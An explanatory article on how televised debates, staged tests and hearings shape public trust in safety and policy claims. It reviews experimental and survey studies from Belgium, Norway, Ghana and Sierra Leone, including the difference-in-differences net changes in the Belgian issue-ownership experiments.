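# How public debates and adversarial tests shape trust in safety claims

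## What are issue credibility and public adversarial demonstrations?

A safety claim is a statement by an organisation that a risky product or way of working will not cause a certain harm, or that the organisation can keep the risk low. Most people cannot check such a claim themselves, but they can watch the organisation defend it in a televised debate with a rival, a crash test, a public challenge to break its lock, or a parliamentary committee hearing. These events are public adversarial demonstrations, in which a claim is challenged by an opponent or a test in front of an audience that can judge the result. Most of the careful research on how audiences respond concerns election debates. Much less concerns safety, and very little concerns AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models.

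Suppose a company that makes electric bicycle batteries says in a press release that its battery does not catch fire, even after damage. Three days later, its chief engineer repeats the claim on stage beside a fire investigator, who has bought six of the batteries in ordinary shops and brought a hammer and a nail to damage them.

The press release shows only that the company wants people to believe the claim, since a company with a bad battery would have published much the same text. People can learn more on Thursday. The investigator can name the conditions under which such batteries burn, the engineer has to answer or visibly fail to, and the audience can see whether the battery burns. Even if the investigator finds nothing wrong, the audience learns something, provided they have reason to think that he was competent and really tried.

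*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment on whether people use this extra information. Subjects answered maths problems with two possible answers, winning 50 cents for a correct choice and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, two of the subjects played experts, who saw the right answer and then told the others "a" or "b", truthfully or not. One expert earned money when the listeners chose correctly and the other when they chose wrongly, and the listeners did not know which was which. The listeners did better than a control group that worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. This was mainly because both experts sometimes told the truth and listeners took agreement as a sign of it. Fines for lying, or a chance that the experimenter would check and correct a statement, often improved decisions further, and for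 the amounts tried a small fine could work as well as a large one. Listeners also improved when the experts gave reasons and replied to each other, even though the experts then always ended up recommending different answers.

But that control group heard nobody, so the experiment does not compare Monday with Thursday. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, came closer to that comparison. A sender saw a number and reported it to a decision-maker, who had to guess whether it was positive or negative. The sender profited from one particular guess, whether or not it was right, and paid more for bigger lies. Decision-makers guessed wrong 27.8% of the time with one sender and 26.0% of the time with two senders who wanted opposite guesses. The researchers conclude that competition did not help. When the two reports pointed in opposite directions,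 the guesses split about evenly.

These senders could only report a number. They could not explain their reports or question each other, and nobody ran a test. Together, the two experiments suggest that contradiction alone is of little use, and that a public contest is useful when it comes with reasons people can weigh and some check that penalizes lying. This inference draws on two quite different games, and it probably holds better for some listeners than for others. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that competing testimony by itself did not bring unsophisticated listeners up to the level of sophisticated ones.

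### Issue credibility and issue ownership

On Thursday, people may revise the company's issue credibility, which is how competent and trustworthy an audience thinks a party or organisation is on one particular issue. Someone can trust a company in general but doubt what it says about fires, or dislike its chief executive but still think its engineers know batteries. Voters who care more about taxes than health can choose a party whose health policy they consider hopeless. Issue credibility also differs from agreement, since someone can believe a government is able to build nuclear power stations and wish that it wouldn't.

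Researchers usually measure issue credibility by asking people to judge the parties. For *Issue Ownership Stability and Change*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Nuytemans (2009) had Belgian voters score each party's competence to determine policy on an issue from 0 to 10. Such answers reflect more than competence. Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere (2015) reviewed the many question wordings used in 35 studies for *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership*. They note that party supporters tend to name their own party as the most competent on almost any issue. They also describe a survey experiment in which Therriault compared the standard question (which party would do a better job?) with questions about which party is better qualified and which has better ideas. The answers differed, and the standard question was the most open to partisan bias. Some researchers instead ask which party has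 the "best policy" on an issue, as Aalberg and Jenssen did in a Norwegian study of televised debates, but that wording encourages people to name the party they agree with.

van der Brug (2017), in *Issue Ownership*, thinks the problem bad enough that researchers should drop competence from their models altogether. His target is the use of competence scores to predict votes, and there the objection bites: if people call a party competent because they already mean to vote for it, the score explains nothing. It has less force when the question is whether an event changed the score. A voter's fondness for a party inflates her answers before and after a debate alike, so a steady fondness drops out of the difference. The remaining worry is that the debate changes the fondness itself, and a charming speaker gains on every issue at once. Researchers can look for this by asking about an issue that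 never came up. The parts do seem able to move separately: Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, found that vote choices and beliefs about candidates shifted during campaigns while policy preferences stayed remarkably stable.

Political scientists say that a party has issue ownership when the public regards it as the most competent on an issue. The term goes back to Budge and Farlie in 1983, but the standard reference is Petrocik (1996). *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* defines ownership as a reputation for being better able than other parties to handle a problem facing the country. Petrocik used the idea to explain American presidential elections between 1960 and 1992. He argued that candidates stress the problems their party is thought to handle better, and that results depend on which problems voters have on their minds.

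Petrocik's account also includes the impression that a party is sincere and committed about a problem, and later writers separated the two ideas. Association is which party comes to mind when people hear of an issue, and competence is which party they think can deal with it. Walgrave and colleagues give the example of immigration, which makes many Europeans think immediately of right-wing populist parties, although many of the same people do not believe those parties have the best solution. Similarly, an oil company may be the first name people think of when they hear of oil spills, but this association does not benefit the company. Below, "ownership" means competence.

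Credibility comes in degrees, but only the party ranked first owns an issue, so a party can gain credibility and still be well behind the owner. An issue is unowned if no party ranks first. In the Belgian study, the unowned issue was defence, on which no party had a strong record, and the researchers expected speakers to gain the most on such issues. On other issues, the advantage shifts with events. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik et al., 2003) calls the economy and the conduct of officials "performance issues". No party owns them automatically, and candidates claim credit when things go well or assign blame when they go badly. A company's reputation for safety seems more like a performance issue than like a party's hold on crime or welfare, since one bad accident can undo it, but nobody has established this analogy by measuring companies.

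### Four types of event

Public adversarial demonstrations differ in who attacks the claim, who sets the conditions, and who gives the verdict. The verdict is the public judgement of who won or whether the claim passed the test.

| Type | Who attacks | Who sets the conditions | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A rival or critic | A broadcaster or host, often after bargaining with both sides | Viewers, pollsters and journalists, and sometimes a vote in the hall |
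| Staged test | A physical or technical trial | The claimant or an outside tester | Whoever reads out the result, unless the audience can see it |
| Open challenge | Anyone who cares to try | The claimant, who writes the rules and offers the prize | The claimant or a jury, unless a success is plain to everyone |
| Hearing | Legislators, judges or opposing lawyers | The committee or the court | The committee or the court, with journalists usually there first |

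Real events mix these. The battery evening is a debate with a staged test in the middle of it.

In a staged test, who sets the conditions matters most, because a company that sets its own can choose easy ones. In an open challenge, an unclaimed prize may mean that the safety claim is true, or that the prize was too small to interest anyone who could disprove it. A debate guarantees a motivated critic, but that critic wants to win, and no measurement at the end shows who was right.

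Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, found that describing a statement as testimony before Congress or a court rarely had a significant effect on how believable respondents found it, even though hearings add an oath and the power to compel an answer. He tested this in a large number of experiments, many of them national surveys. The result is evidence against the idea that the prestige of the setting lends credibility. It doesn't show what effect good questioning would have, because respondents were only told that testimony had taken place and did not watch a cross-examination.

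### How to tell whether an event changed anything

Suppose a survey on Friday finds more trust in the battery company among people who watched on Thursday than among people who didn't. This is very little evidence that watching increased their trust. The viewers may own one of the batteries or work in the trade, and they may already have trusted the company more. Viewers of political debates also select themselves, by interest and by party.

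The clean solution is to randomly assign who watches. Researchers can seldom do that with a real broadcast, so many rely on quasi-experiments, which compare exposed and unexposed people without fully random assignment. For example, Santana-Pereira and Nina (2023) used one in *Does Exposure to Televised Debates Change the Weight of Different Criteria* to study the 2014 debate between the lead candidates for the presidency of the European Commission.

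Two additions make the comparison much stronger. A prior measurement, taken before the event, shows where each person started. A control group, made up of comparable people who did not see the event, shows what would have happened anyway. Together they give the net change, which statisticians call difference-in-differences:

net change = (exposed after − exposed before) − (control after − control before)

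A comparison from the Belgian study shows why the second bracket matters. Walgrave and colleagues inserted a fake item into a real news programme, in which a party leader spoke for about half a minute on an issue that the party already owned. Among people who saw the item, the party's competence score went from 7.15 to 7.10. In the control group, which saw the same programme without the item, the score fell from 7.11 to 6.74. The net change is −0.05 − (−0.37), or +0.32 on an eleven-point scale, an effect that the first group's scores alone would not show. Something in the campaign was lowering the scores, and the appearance prevented most of the drop.

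The calculation assumes that both groups would have moved by the same amount without the event. How safe that assumption is depends on how the researchers form the groups. The Monkey Cage's *Issue ownership* (2009), a blog post about the Belgian study, includes the complaint that viewers had volunteered and that assignment was not random. The volunteering does limit whom the result applies to: about 72% of the participants were men, and 43% had been to university, compared with 12% of the Flemish population. It does not undermine the comparison, because the control group had volunteered too. The researchers sorted people into groups that matched on age, sex, education, party preference and political interest, and they claim that this has the same effect as randomisation. That claim is slightly too strong, because matching balances the traits that the researchers measured, while random assignment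 tends to balance the others as well.

Outside the laboratory, the control group is exposed to the debate too, because people who skip it hear about it at work the next morning or see the highlights on their phones. The net change will therefore tend to understate the debate's effect on the public as a whole.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Even a well-measured net change in audience opinion does not show whether the audience was right to change its mind. Reputation can differ from actual performance for a long time. Americans consistently trust Republicans more on national security and crime, and Democrats more on education and the environment, but Egan (2013) found in *Partisan Priorities* that neither party performs better on the issues it "owns".

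Suppose there are ten battery makers, five with safe batteries and five without, and the public gives all of them 6 out of 10 for fire safety. After a series of glossy demonstrations, every company scores 8. Average trust has risen by two points, but the scores still don't help shoppers choose a safe battery. Now suppose the companies face hard tests instead, after which the safe ones score 7 and the unsafe ones 3. Average trust has fallen from 6 to 5, but the scores now help shoppers tell safe companies from unsafe ones. Trust is better placed when it follows the facts more closely, whether the average rises, falls or stays the same. In an experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, decision-makers made errors in both directions, sometimes believing a false report and sometimes disbelieving a true one.

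To find out whether trust has become better placed, a researcher needs to know the truth independently of the audience. Boudreau and McCubbins chose maths problems because they have correct answers, whereas nobody can readily say which candidate or verdict is "correct". Safety claims fall somewhere in between. Some can be checked at once, as when a battery burns on stage, but a claim that some accident is very unlikely may take decades to check. Election debates about pensions or taxes usually have no agreed answer, so a study can measure how much a party's credibility rose without showing whether the party deserved it.

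## Does a televised debate change which party people trust on an issue?

In a Norwegian study, televised debates changed which party people trusted on an issue. *Do Television Debates in Multiparty Systems affect Viewers?* (Aalberg and Jenssen, 2007) reports a quasi-experiment on pre-election debates with people about to vote for the first time. According to Walgrave and colleagues' summary, parties that did well in a debate gained credibility on the issue they had debated, and the "winning" party seemed better able to deal with it.

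The summary calls the gains significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but they could still be tiny. The whole electorate may not shift as much, since first-time voters have had little time to get used to a party. "Doing well" is also a judgement, and it may depend on whom the person making it liked before the debate.

Norway's party system probably made it easier for the debate to change which party people trusted. Where only two parties matter, most voters will always think one of them is better on an issue, and it takes a lot to change which one. Where several parties have similar positions, as in Norway or Belgium, each constantly tries to win trust on issues where voters prefer its closest rival. Trust would probably shift less in Britain or the United States, though nobody has run the same study in both kinds of system.

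*This time it's different*, a later quasi-experiment in 24 countries, also studied young people and found that exposure to the 2014 European Commission debate raised their involvement in politics and their support for the European Union. Neither effect is a change in issue credibility, because a viewer can become more interested in Europe without thinking that any candidate would handle unemployment better than the others.

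### What half a minute of television can do

Walgrave and colleagues used news items instead of a debate so that they could control who saw what. The leaders of the five main Flemish parties each recorded a statement of about 30 seconds on each of six issues. The researchers made 12 news items from these 30 statements, some with one leader and some with two, and put each item into a real bulletin from the Belgian public broadcaster. The regular newsreader introduced it, wearing the same clothes as in the rest of the programme. In April 2007, some weeks before a general election, 4,920 members of an online panel watched at home, 394 of them as the control group. They all scored the parties' competence in an earlier survey and again after watching.

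The 12 items covered six situations, each in two versions with different leaders, so that one unusually good or bad speaker could not produce a result alone. In three situations, a single leader spoke about an issue their own party owned, an issue another party owned, or defence, which the researchers treated as unowned. In the other three, two leaders appeared in the same item.

None of this was a debate, so there was no winner. Each leader spoke to an interviewer whom viewers neither saw nor heard. When two leaders appeared, viewers heard a prepared statement from each and no reply to either.

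The stimulus was weak because it was a routine item with no footage or drama, and viewers had probably seen hundreds like it. But before respondents were asked about competence, they answered a series of questions about the politicians who had just appeared, which probably made them remember the item better than they would have remembered an ordinary evening's news.

The net changes come from the published averages, using the subtraction explained in the previous section. For example, the net change for a lone speaker on an unowned issue is +0.33 − (−0.02) = +0.35.

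| Who spoke, and on which issue | Change among people who saw the item | Change in the control group | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader, own party's issue | −0.05 | −0.37 | +0.32 |
| One leader, another party's issue | +0.27 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| One leader, unowned issue | +0.33 | −0.02 | +0.35 |
| Owner, beside a challenger | −0.07 | −0.26 | +0.19 |
| Challenger, beside the owner | +0.01 | −0.16 | +0.17 |
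| Two leaders, unowned issue | +0.34 | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| Two leaders, a third party's issue | +0.18 | −0.16 | +0.34 |

The article prints the challenger's change as −0.01, but the score rose from 6.11 to 6.12. Walgrave and colleagues publish slightly different net figures of 0.31, 0.17 and 0.37 for the three kinds of lone speaker.

All the net changes are positive but small, though the leaders had only half a minute. A rise of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 10 is equivalent to about one viewer in three raising the party's score by one point and the rest leaving it unchanged.

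A weakness of the whole table is that all seven rows use the same control group, and only about 300 of its members answered the questions needed for each row. If those people happened to be in a sour mood in April, every net change is too large. The own-issue result depends on them most, because the entire +0.32 comes from the control group's fall. Walgrave and colleagues admit that they have no ready explanation for that fall. Their best guess is that campaigns wear down parties' reputations, as parties start to talk about each other's issues to blur which party owns which issue. This explanation fits the control group's significant declines, which involved all the parties and several issues, but the researchers did not test it.

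### Do speakers gain most on unowned issues?

Walgrave and colleagues expected a party to gain most on an issue no party owned, less on an issue another party owned, and hardly anything on its own issue. They conclude that the results support this. Among people who saw a lone speaker, the changes do appear to fit, at +0.33 on the unowned issue, +0.27 on another party's and −0.05 on the party's own.

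The net changes look different, at +0.35, +0.22 and +0.32. A party speaking about its own issue did almost as well as one speaking about an unowned issue, although the first only avoided a loss while the second made a visible gain. Avoiding a loss of a third of a point is worth as much as gaining a third of a point, if the loss would otherwise have happened.

The researchers based their expectation on the idea that a party that has already convinced most of the people it can convince has fewer left to win over than a party with a low score. In support, they report a strong negative correlation (r = −.73) between a party's starting score and its later change, meaning that parties with low scores rose and parties with high scores did not. But the correlation was even stronger (−.92) in the control group, which had seen no party leader, so persuasion by a party leader can't be the reason. Both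 correlations come from only seven pairs of averages, the same ones used for the table above. Correlating the starting scores with the net changes instead gives about −0.03, which is essentially no relationship.

So the immediate results give little reason to think that unowned issues are special, but the later results give more. In June, two months after the broadcast and a few days before the election, 4,414 of the participants scored the parties again. Nearly all the gains had disappeared. Only a party whose speaker had appeared alone on an unowned issue was still ahead, by 0.20 points (p = .031, meaning that if the item had no lasting effect, a difference this large would turn up about 3% of the time).

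Walgrave and colleagues suggest that viewers had learned something. Most Flemish voters already knew the Greens' views on the climate, so they learned nothing from hearing them again. They probably did not know that the Greens had a worked-out position on defence, and hearing it gave them a reason to score the party higher even after they had forgotten the clip. This explanation is plausible, and it would matter a good deal for any new subject on which the public has no settled view of which party is best.

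The evidence for it is thin, though. With six situations to check, there is roughly a one in six chance that at least one would show a p-value this low even if no effect had lasted. The situation in which two leaders spoke about defence is also hard to reconcile with the theory. It produced the largest immediate gain and gave viewers just as much to learn, yet that gain did not last. Defence was also the only unowned issue in the experiment. The researchers' earlier study of ownership had not covered it, and they classed it as unowned because no party had a strong record on it and it received very little attention. The result may therefore concern obscure issues, or defence in particular, as much as unowned ones.

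The study does not show how quickly the other gains faded. Walgrave and colleagues write that most had disappeared within a few weeks, but they measured only once after the day itself, at two months, so the gains might have gone by the next morning or lasted until May. The fading also took place during an election campaign, when every party was constantly on television. A party's gain could have disappeared because viewers forgot the clip, or because they had since heard four other parties on the same subject.

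### Standing next to the issue's owner

The items with two leaders come closest to a debate, because a debate puts rivals on the same stage. The researchers expected each leader's claim to partly cancel the other's, but in general this did not happen. They compared the net changes for items with one leader and items with two on each kind of issue, and none of the three differences was significant. On defence, two leaders from different parties both gained, by at least as much as leaders who appeared alone.

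That is possible because one party can gain credibility without another losing it. Two speakers can both persuade an audience that they have thought about a subject, even though only one of them can be ranked first.

Walgrave and colleagues found one exception. In two of the items, the party that owned the issue appeared beside a challenger: the far-right Vlaams Belang beside the liberals on crime, and the Greens beside the socialists on climate. The challengers' average score stayed at 6.1, whereas lone leaders who spoke about another party's issue had raised their party's score by 0.27. The researchers conclude that the owner's presence entirely neutralised the challenger's message. They argue that this helps explain why issue ownership is so stable in real life, since journalists like to balance one party's statement with its opponent's.

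If Walgrave and colleagues are right, debates should hardly ever help a challenger, because the owner of the issue is usually on the stage. But their result is much weaker than their conclusion. The challengers' score did not move, while the control group's score for the same parties fell by 0.16. The challengers' net change was therefore +0.17, exactly the net figure they report for leaders speaking alone on another party's issue. Neither the challengers' change nor the control group's was significant, so the true effect of standing beside the owner could well be zero, or equally well the same as the effect of speaking alone.

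Before the broadcast, viewers also trusted the parties that supposedly owned crime and climate less on those issues than they trusted the challengers, rating their competence at 5.21 on average, compared with 6.11 for the challengers. Walgrave and colleagues had taken ownership from earlier research, which combined population surveys with party manifestos and activity in parliament, and their own panel was more educated and more interested in politics than the Flemish public. Vlaams Belang probably explains the low average for owners, since many people will think of it first when they hear about crime and still score it close to zero. The published averages combine the two items, so this can't be checked directly. Under the definition of ownership used here, it is hard to call this a test of an owner against a challenger.

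The parties being compared also started from different averages. The politicians who spoke alone on another party's issue were a socialist on crime and the leader of Vlaams Belang on pensions, and their parties started from an average of only 3.68. The challengers, the liberals on crime and the socialists on climate, started from a much higher average. Walgrave and colleagues concede that their test is not conclusive because they never showed the same statement both alone and alongside another party's. In a conclusive test, half of the viewers would see a clip of the liberal leader on crime by itself, and the other half would see the same clip with a statement from the party that owns the issue.

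The Norwegian parties did gain credibility while sharing a stage with their competitors. This need not conflict with the Belgian result, even if that result is taken at face value, because one party can do better than another in a debate. A leader may get a question they hadn't prepared for, or an opponent may point out that the sums don't add up. The Belgian leaders brought written notes and a spokesperson to the recording, and all of them did several takes to get the message right. The Belgian experiment therefore measured what happens when a party puts its case as well as it can in half a minute. It could not measure what happens when a claim fails under challenge in front of the audience, which is the more interesting question for judging public adversarial demonstrations.

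### Viewers who already like the party

In their 2009 article, Walgrave and colleagues found almost no differences between viewers in how much they changed their opinions. Whether people intended to vote for the party made no difference, and neither did their opinion of the leader who spoke. People with very high or very low opinions of a party's competence changed them less than people in the middle did, but only in three of the six situations, and in a fourth they changed them more. All the characteristics together explained less than 7% of the variation in any situation. The researchers had expected supporters to respond more, and they call the absence of such a pattern remarkable.

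A later paper by two of the same researchers and a new colleague comes to the opposite conclusion. In *The Limits of Issue Ownership Dynamics*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch analyse two experiments with lone speakers, one from the 2007 campaign with 1,365 people and one from the 2009 campaign with 613. Before the broadcast, participants rated how far they agreed with each party's ideas, from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how much the clip changed a party's score on the issue at each level of agreement.

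| Viewer's earlier rating of the party | Effect of the clip in 2007 | Effect of the clip in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 4 | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| 6 | +0.26 | +0.38 |
| 9 | +0.41 | +0.58 |

People who strongly disliked the party did not shift at all, and people who liked it shifted more than twice as much as people who mildly disliked it. The researchers compare party preference to a screen, an old idea in the study of elections, which holds that voters accept only what suits the party they like.

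The 2007 experiment in this paper appears to be the one described above, since the panel, campaign and six issues are the same. So two analyses of the same data have produced different answers, and only the 2009 experiment is new. The second analysis of the 2007 data is probably better. The first examined each situation separately, with between 197 and 313 people at a time, and recorded voting intention as yes or no. A Green voter who quite likes the socialists and one who loathes them both count as "no", although the theory predicts that they will react differently to a socialist on television. The second analysis combined the lone-speaker groups and used the full range of the rating. It also had many more comparisons, because its control group included viewers' scores for parties and issues they had not just seen.

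The new experiment assigned people to groups at random, but it does not fully settle the question. Across all participants, the clips had no significant effect on average (+0.08, p = .223). Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch attribute this to a scandal involving Bart Somers, the leader of the Flemish liberals, whom two of the five groups had watched. Between the first survey and the broadcast, a document came out in which he promised a member of another party four years of salary at public expense in return for changing sides. When the researchers left out the two Somers groups, the average effect rose to +0.33, and the pattern in the table appeared. Even then, the evidence that supporters responded more than others was weak (p = .071, with 402 people left).

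Leaving out Somers is reasonable, since a bribery story in the middle of the experiment could have distorted the results. But if the researchers did so after seeing that the full data showed nothing, the choice makes their result look firmer than it is. In both 2007 and the reduced 2009 data, each extra point of liking for the party added about 0.05 to the effect of the clip, which supports their conclusion. On this evidence, it is fairly likely that supporters respond more. It is less likely that opponents never respond, because each viewer saw only one clip, and the researchers acknowledge that repeated messages might affect them.

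If this is right, average credibility can rise while disagreement grows. After watching the 2007 clip, a viewer who had rated the party at 9 would rate its credibility on the issue about 0.4 points higher than she otherwise would have, while the rating from a viewer who had put the party at 0 would not change. Their average would rise by about 0.2, but their ratings would be further apart. A poll that reported only the average would make the clip look like a success for the party, even though it hadn't persuaded the viewer who doubted the party.

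Viewers' average opinion of Somers fell only from 5.4 to 4.9 after the affair, but including the groups that saw him lowered the average effect of all the clips from +0.33 to +0.08. His statements concerned ordinary policy, not the affair. Viewers who had just lost some trust in his honesty seem to have stopped giving his party credit for competence. However, the experiment was not designed to test this, and the affair may have hurt his whole party, not just his ability to persuade.

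*The Limits of Issue Ownership Dynamics* also found that hearing a leader on one issue did not change the scores viewers gave on other issues. Half a minute about crime affected only what people thought of the party on crime. This is reassuring for anyone worried that a charming speaker gains on every issue at once, but it may not hold for a 90-minute debate, in which viewers have far more time to take a liking to someone.

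### From the person on stage to the party

Debates add a step that is easy to overlook. The audience watches people, and in many countries it then votes for parties. Lindemann and Stoetzer (2021), in *The effect of televised candidate debates on the support for political parties*, start from this difficulty. Debates began in American campaigns, where voters choose between the two people on the screen. European broadcasters have copied the format for parliamentary elections, in which a good evening for the candidate helps the party only if viewers carry the impression over from one to the other. (Their paper lists the Norwegian study as an example from Sweden, which is a mistake.)

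Support for a party is also a broader judgement than its credibility on one issue. A party that rises in the polls after a debate about taxes has not necessarily become more trusted on taxes, because viewers may have warmed to its candidate instead. A debate can also change what voters think of a party on an issue without changing their vote. Le Pennec and Pons found no effect of televised debates on how people form their vote choice, but this doesn't rule out an effect on issue credibility.

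### From a higher score to first place

The Belgian clips changed parties' scores, but whether they changed which party people trusted *most* depends on how far behind the party started.

On climate and family policy, the parties that owned the issues began with an average score of 7.15. The lone leaders who took up another party's issue, crime or pensions, began at 3.68 and reached 3.95. These are different issues, so one can't subtract one figure from the other, but most people would still not trust a party at 3.95 to handle the issue. Walgrave and colleagues say that a poor score is fairly easy to improve, but that improving it will bring in few extra votes unless the party can displace the issue's owner.

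A party does sometimes take an issue from the party that owns it. Walgrave and colleagues mention Bill Clinton, who took crime from the Republicans in 1992, and the party of the populist Pim Fortuyn, which took immigration from the Dutch liberals. Clinton did it by repeatedly showing his commitment to law and order. One debate could have been part of such an effort, but the Belgian results don't suggest that one appearance would have been enough, since most gains had largely faded after two months. News coverage also tends to favour the party that is already ahead on an issue, because journalists who need a quotation on the environment will usually ring the Greens.

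The parties whose leaders spoke about defence, by contrast, began with averages between about 4.5 and 4.8. These were so close that a gain of a third of a point could put a party in front, though the lead might last only until another party's leader appeared on television.

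## How large and lasting are debate effects across countries?

The Belgian clips raised parties' scores by about a third of a point, and most of the gain had disappeared two months later. The largest study of real debates finds no lasting effect on votes, even though real debates are longer than the clips, reach millions of people and make rivals answer each other. Experiments in Ghana and Sierra Leone, however, find that debates change minds. Both results are probably right, and much of the difference seems to come from how much else voters were hearing.

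### 56 debates and no visible effect on votes

Le Pennec and Pons collected surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. Interviewers asked people before the election how they intended to vote, and asked most of them again afterwards how they had voted. Voters whose two answers match had already chosen by the first interview, while those who changed their answer or didn't know at first chose later.

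Sixty days before an election, 71% of voters gave the same answer they would give after it. On the last day, 88% did. So at least 17% of voters settle their choice in the final two months, or 29% if the 12% whose answers still didn't match on the last day all decided at the last minute. Campaigns therefore change many voters' minds, but it is unclear how much of this change comes from debates.

The study uses 56 televised debates between candidates for president or prime minister, from 31 of the elections and seven of the countries. Most of the surveys reached a new random set of people every day, so Tuesday's respondents closely resemble Thursday's. If a debate on Wednesday night helps people decide, more of Thursday's answers should match the eventual vote. Economists call this an event study. It compares people just before and just after an event, across many events at once.

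The share of matching answers rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a day as the election approaches, even without a debate. A simple comparison of answers before and after a debate would count that rise as part of the debate's effect. Because the debates took place between 5 and 44 days before the vote, the researchers could estimate the usual rise at each stage of a campaign and subtract it.

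No detectable effect remained. In the three days after a debate, the share of matching answers was 0.7 percentage points lower than on the day of the debate, a difference that chance could easily produce. The largest increase compatible with the data is 0.5 points, about 3% of the 17-point rise over the whole campaign.

Unlike a comparison of average support for, say, the governing party, this method can detect debate effects that cancel each other out. If the challenger wins over 2% of voters in one debate and the incumbent wins over 2% in the next, average support for incumbents does not change, so a simple poll comparison would show no effect. Le Pennec and Pons would still see one, because in both cases the converts' answers match their vote only if the interviewer reaches them after the debate. They also looked separately at first debates, close races, multiparty elections, young voters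 and people who had watched, and found no convincing effect in any of them. When they estimated the effect of each debate separately, 30 estimates were below zero and 22 above, with no sign that any one debate had turned an election.

### Brief swings could escape the measure

The method is much worse at detecting a change of mind that doesn't last. Suppose a voter switches to the challenger for a week after a debate, then returns to her usual party. Her answer before the debate matches her eventual vote, but her answer just afterwards doesn't, which lowers the share of matching answers. Lasting changes raise that share, so if a debate produces both kinds of change, the two effects partly cancel.

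Le Pennec and Pons consider this unlikely, but they check for it by measuring how much the parties' support changes from day to day. In the three days after a debate, it changed by 1.4 points more than on the day of the debate. The evidence for this is weak, since support was also unusually volatile the day before. They conclude that debates, if anything, briefly move a few voters away from their final choice. The published margin of error is consistent with that, since it runs from a fall of about 1.9 points in matching answers to a rise of 0.5. The study is good evidence against large, lasting conversions but much weaker evidence about short ones.

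The study also has some bearing on credibility. Eleven of the surveys asked the same questions about the candidates before and after the election, and at least one of these questions was about credibility on an issue, namely which party was best to handle the economic crisis. Debates had no significant effect on whether people's two answers matched. However, the researchers combined such questions with factual ones, such as whether Bush or Kerry favoured a higher minimum wage. The comparison would also not detect credibility that a party gained after a debate and lost before the second interview.

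Finally, the method compares voters within one election, so it can't capture how a debate changes which candidates run. In June 2024 Joe Biden debated Donald Trump so poorly that his own party pressed him to withdraw, and he did less than four weeks later. This was an unusually large effect for a campaign event, and it came about because politicians and donors reacted to the debate. Comparing voters' intentions just before and after the debate would have missed most of it.

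### Ghana: partisans warm to the other side

Before Ghana's 2016 parliamentary elections, two civic bodies organised debates between candidates for local seats. *The moderating effect of debates on political attitudes* (Brierley, Ofosu and Kramon, 2019) reports an experiment in which people used smartphones to watch or listen to recordings from three constituencies. The researchers assigned the recordings at random.

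Of the 1,991 participants, 391 saw the candidates talk about their background and values, 409 saw them discuss education and unemployment, 402 saw both parts, 391 heard only the audio of both parts, and 398 were the control group. According to Kamur's policy brief, *The Moderating Effect of Debates in Ghana*, the control group watched a non-political video of about the same length. But according to *The impact of parliamentary debates on Ghana's 2016 elections*, an IGC blog post by the research team, the control group only answered the survey. A video would be the better control, because people may give more generous answers after a friendly visitor shows them something, whatever it is.

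People who had followed the debate rated the candidates about 5% higher on a seven-point scale, and minor-party candidates 11.5% higher. A 5% increase is at most about a third of a point, so the average gain was about as modest as the one from the Belgian clips.

Surprisingly, the voters who responded were those who supported one of the two main parties. They rated the opponent higher but did not become fonder of their own candidate. They also became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for their own party's candidate and about 2 points more likely to say they would vote for another party's. The other 4 points presumably reflect people who became undecided or decided not to vote. Strong and moderate partisans responded about equally, but Kamur reports no detectable effect on swing voters, even in favour of the candidate who won the debate.

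The Ghanaian result is close to the reverse of the Belgian pattern, in which clips helped a party among people who already liked it and did nothing among those who disliked it. A likely reason is that the Ghanaians got more new information. Belgians who disliked a party heard half a minute from a leader they had known for years, while Ghanaian partisans heard a local candidate from the other side explain plans for schools and jobs at length, possibly for the first time.

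Approval and disapproval ratings that a separate group of 244 people entered on a tablet while watching support this. During the personal introductions, partisans were very positive about their own candidate and very negative about the opponent. The gap narrowed when the candidates turned to policy.

Two days later, the researchers questioned a random tenth of the participants again. On average, the effect had disappeared. It lasted among partisans in communities where both parties were competitive but not in party strongholds, perhaps because partisans there live among neighbours who all support the same side. But this follow-up included only about 200 people, split between five groups and two kinds of community, so the difference should be tested in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

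### Sierra Leone: a gain in the official count

Participants in Ghana who said they would vote for an opponent may not have done so. In *Debates*, Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2018) could check actual votes. Before Sierra Leone's 2012 parliamentary elections, the independent organisation Search for Common Ground hosted and filmed debates in 14 constituencies. In the five weeks before the vote, a mobile cinema showed the films to large public gatherings. The researchers randomly chose which of 224 polling centres got a screening.

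At the centres with screenings, the candidates whom an expert panel judged to have debated best gained an average of 3.5 percentage points in the official returns. That is a lot for a country where 89% of exit poll respondents had voted for the party historically associated with their ethnic group. But it would not have changed who won. The margins between first and second place ranged from 14 to 75 points, and even if all 3.5 points had come from the leader, the gap would have narrowed by only 7.

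Some of the gain may have come from campaigning rather than the debate, because candidates made more visits and gave more gifts where the cinema had been. To separate the debate's effect from that of the extra campaigning, Bidwell and colleagues also showed the debates privately to individuals on tablets. The effects were smaller but still significant. Other people got only a journalist's account of the candidates' policies and qualifications, or only clips in which the candidates talked about themselves. The account and the clips each changed what people thought of the candidates, but only the full debate changed how they voted.

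Trust also seems to have become better placed. People who had seen the debates knew more about the candidates' positions and more often voted for someone who shared their policy views. They also moved towards the candidates that experts had rated highest. However, debating well is a different skill from governing well, and charm can influence experts as well as voters.

The researchers then followed the winners into office. They had chosen 14 of 28 constituencies at random to hold debates, so they could compare members of parliament from places with and without one. In their first year, those from debate constituencies held twice as many meetings with constituents and spent two and a half times as much of a discretionary public fund on local development. These findings are tentative because they cover only 28 politicians, and the two groups did not differ in how they took part in parliamentary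 sittings. Still, they suggest a benefit that surveys of trust would miss, which is that a promise made on film in front of a rival may be harder to forget.

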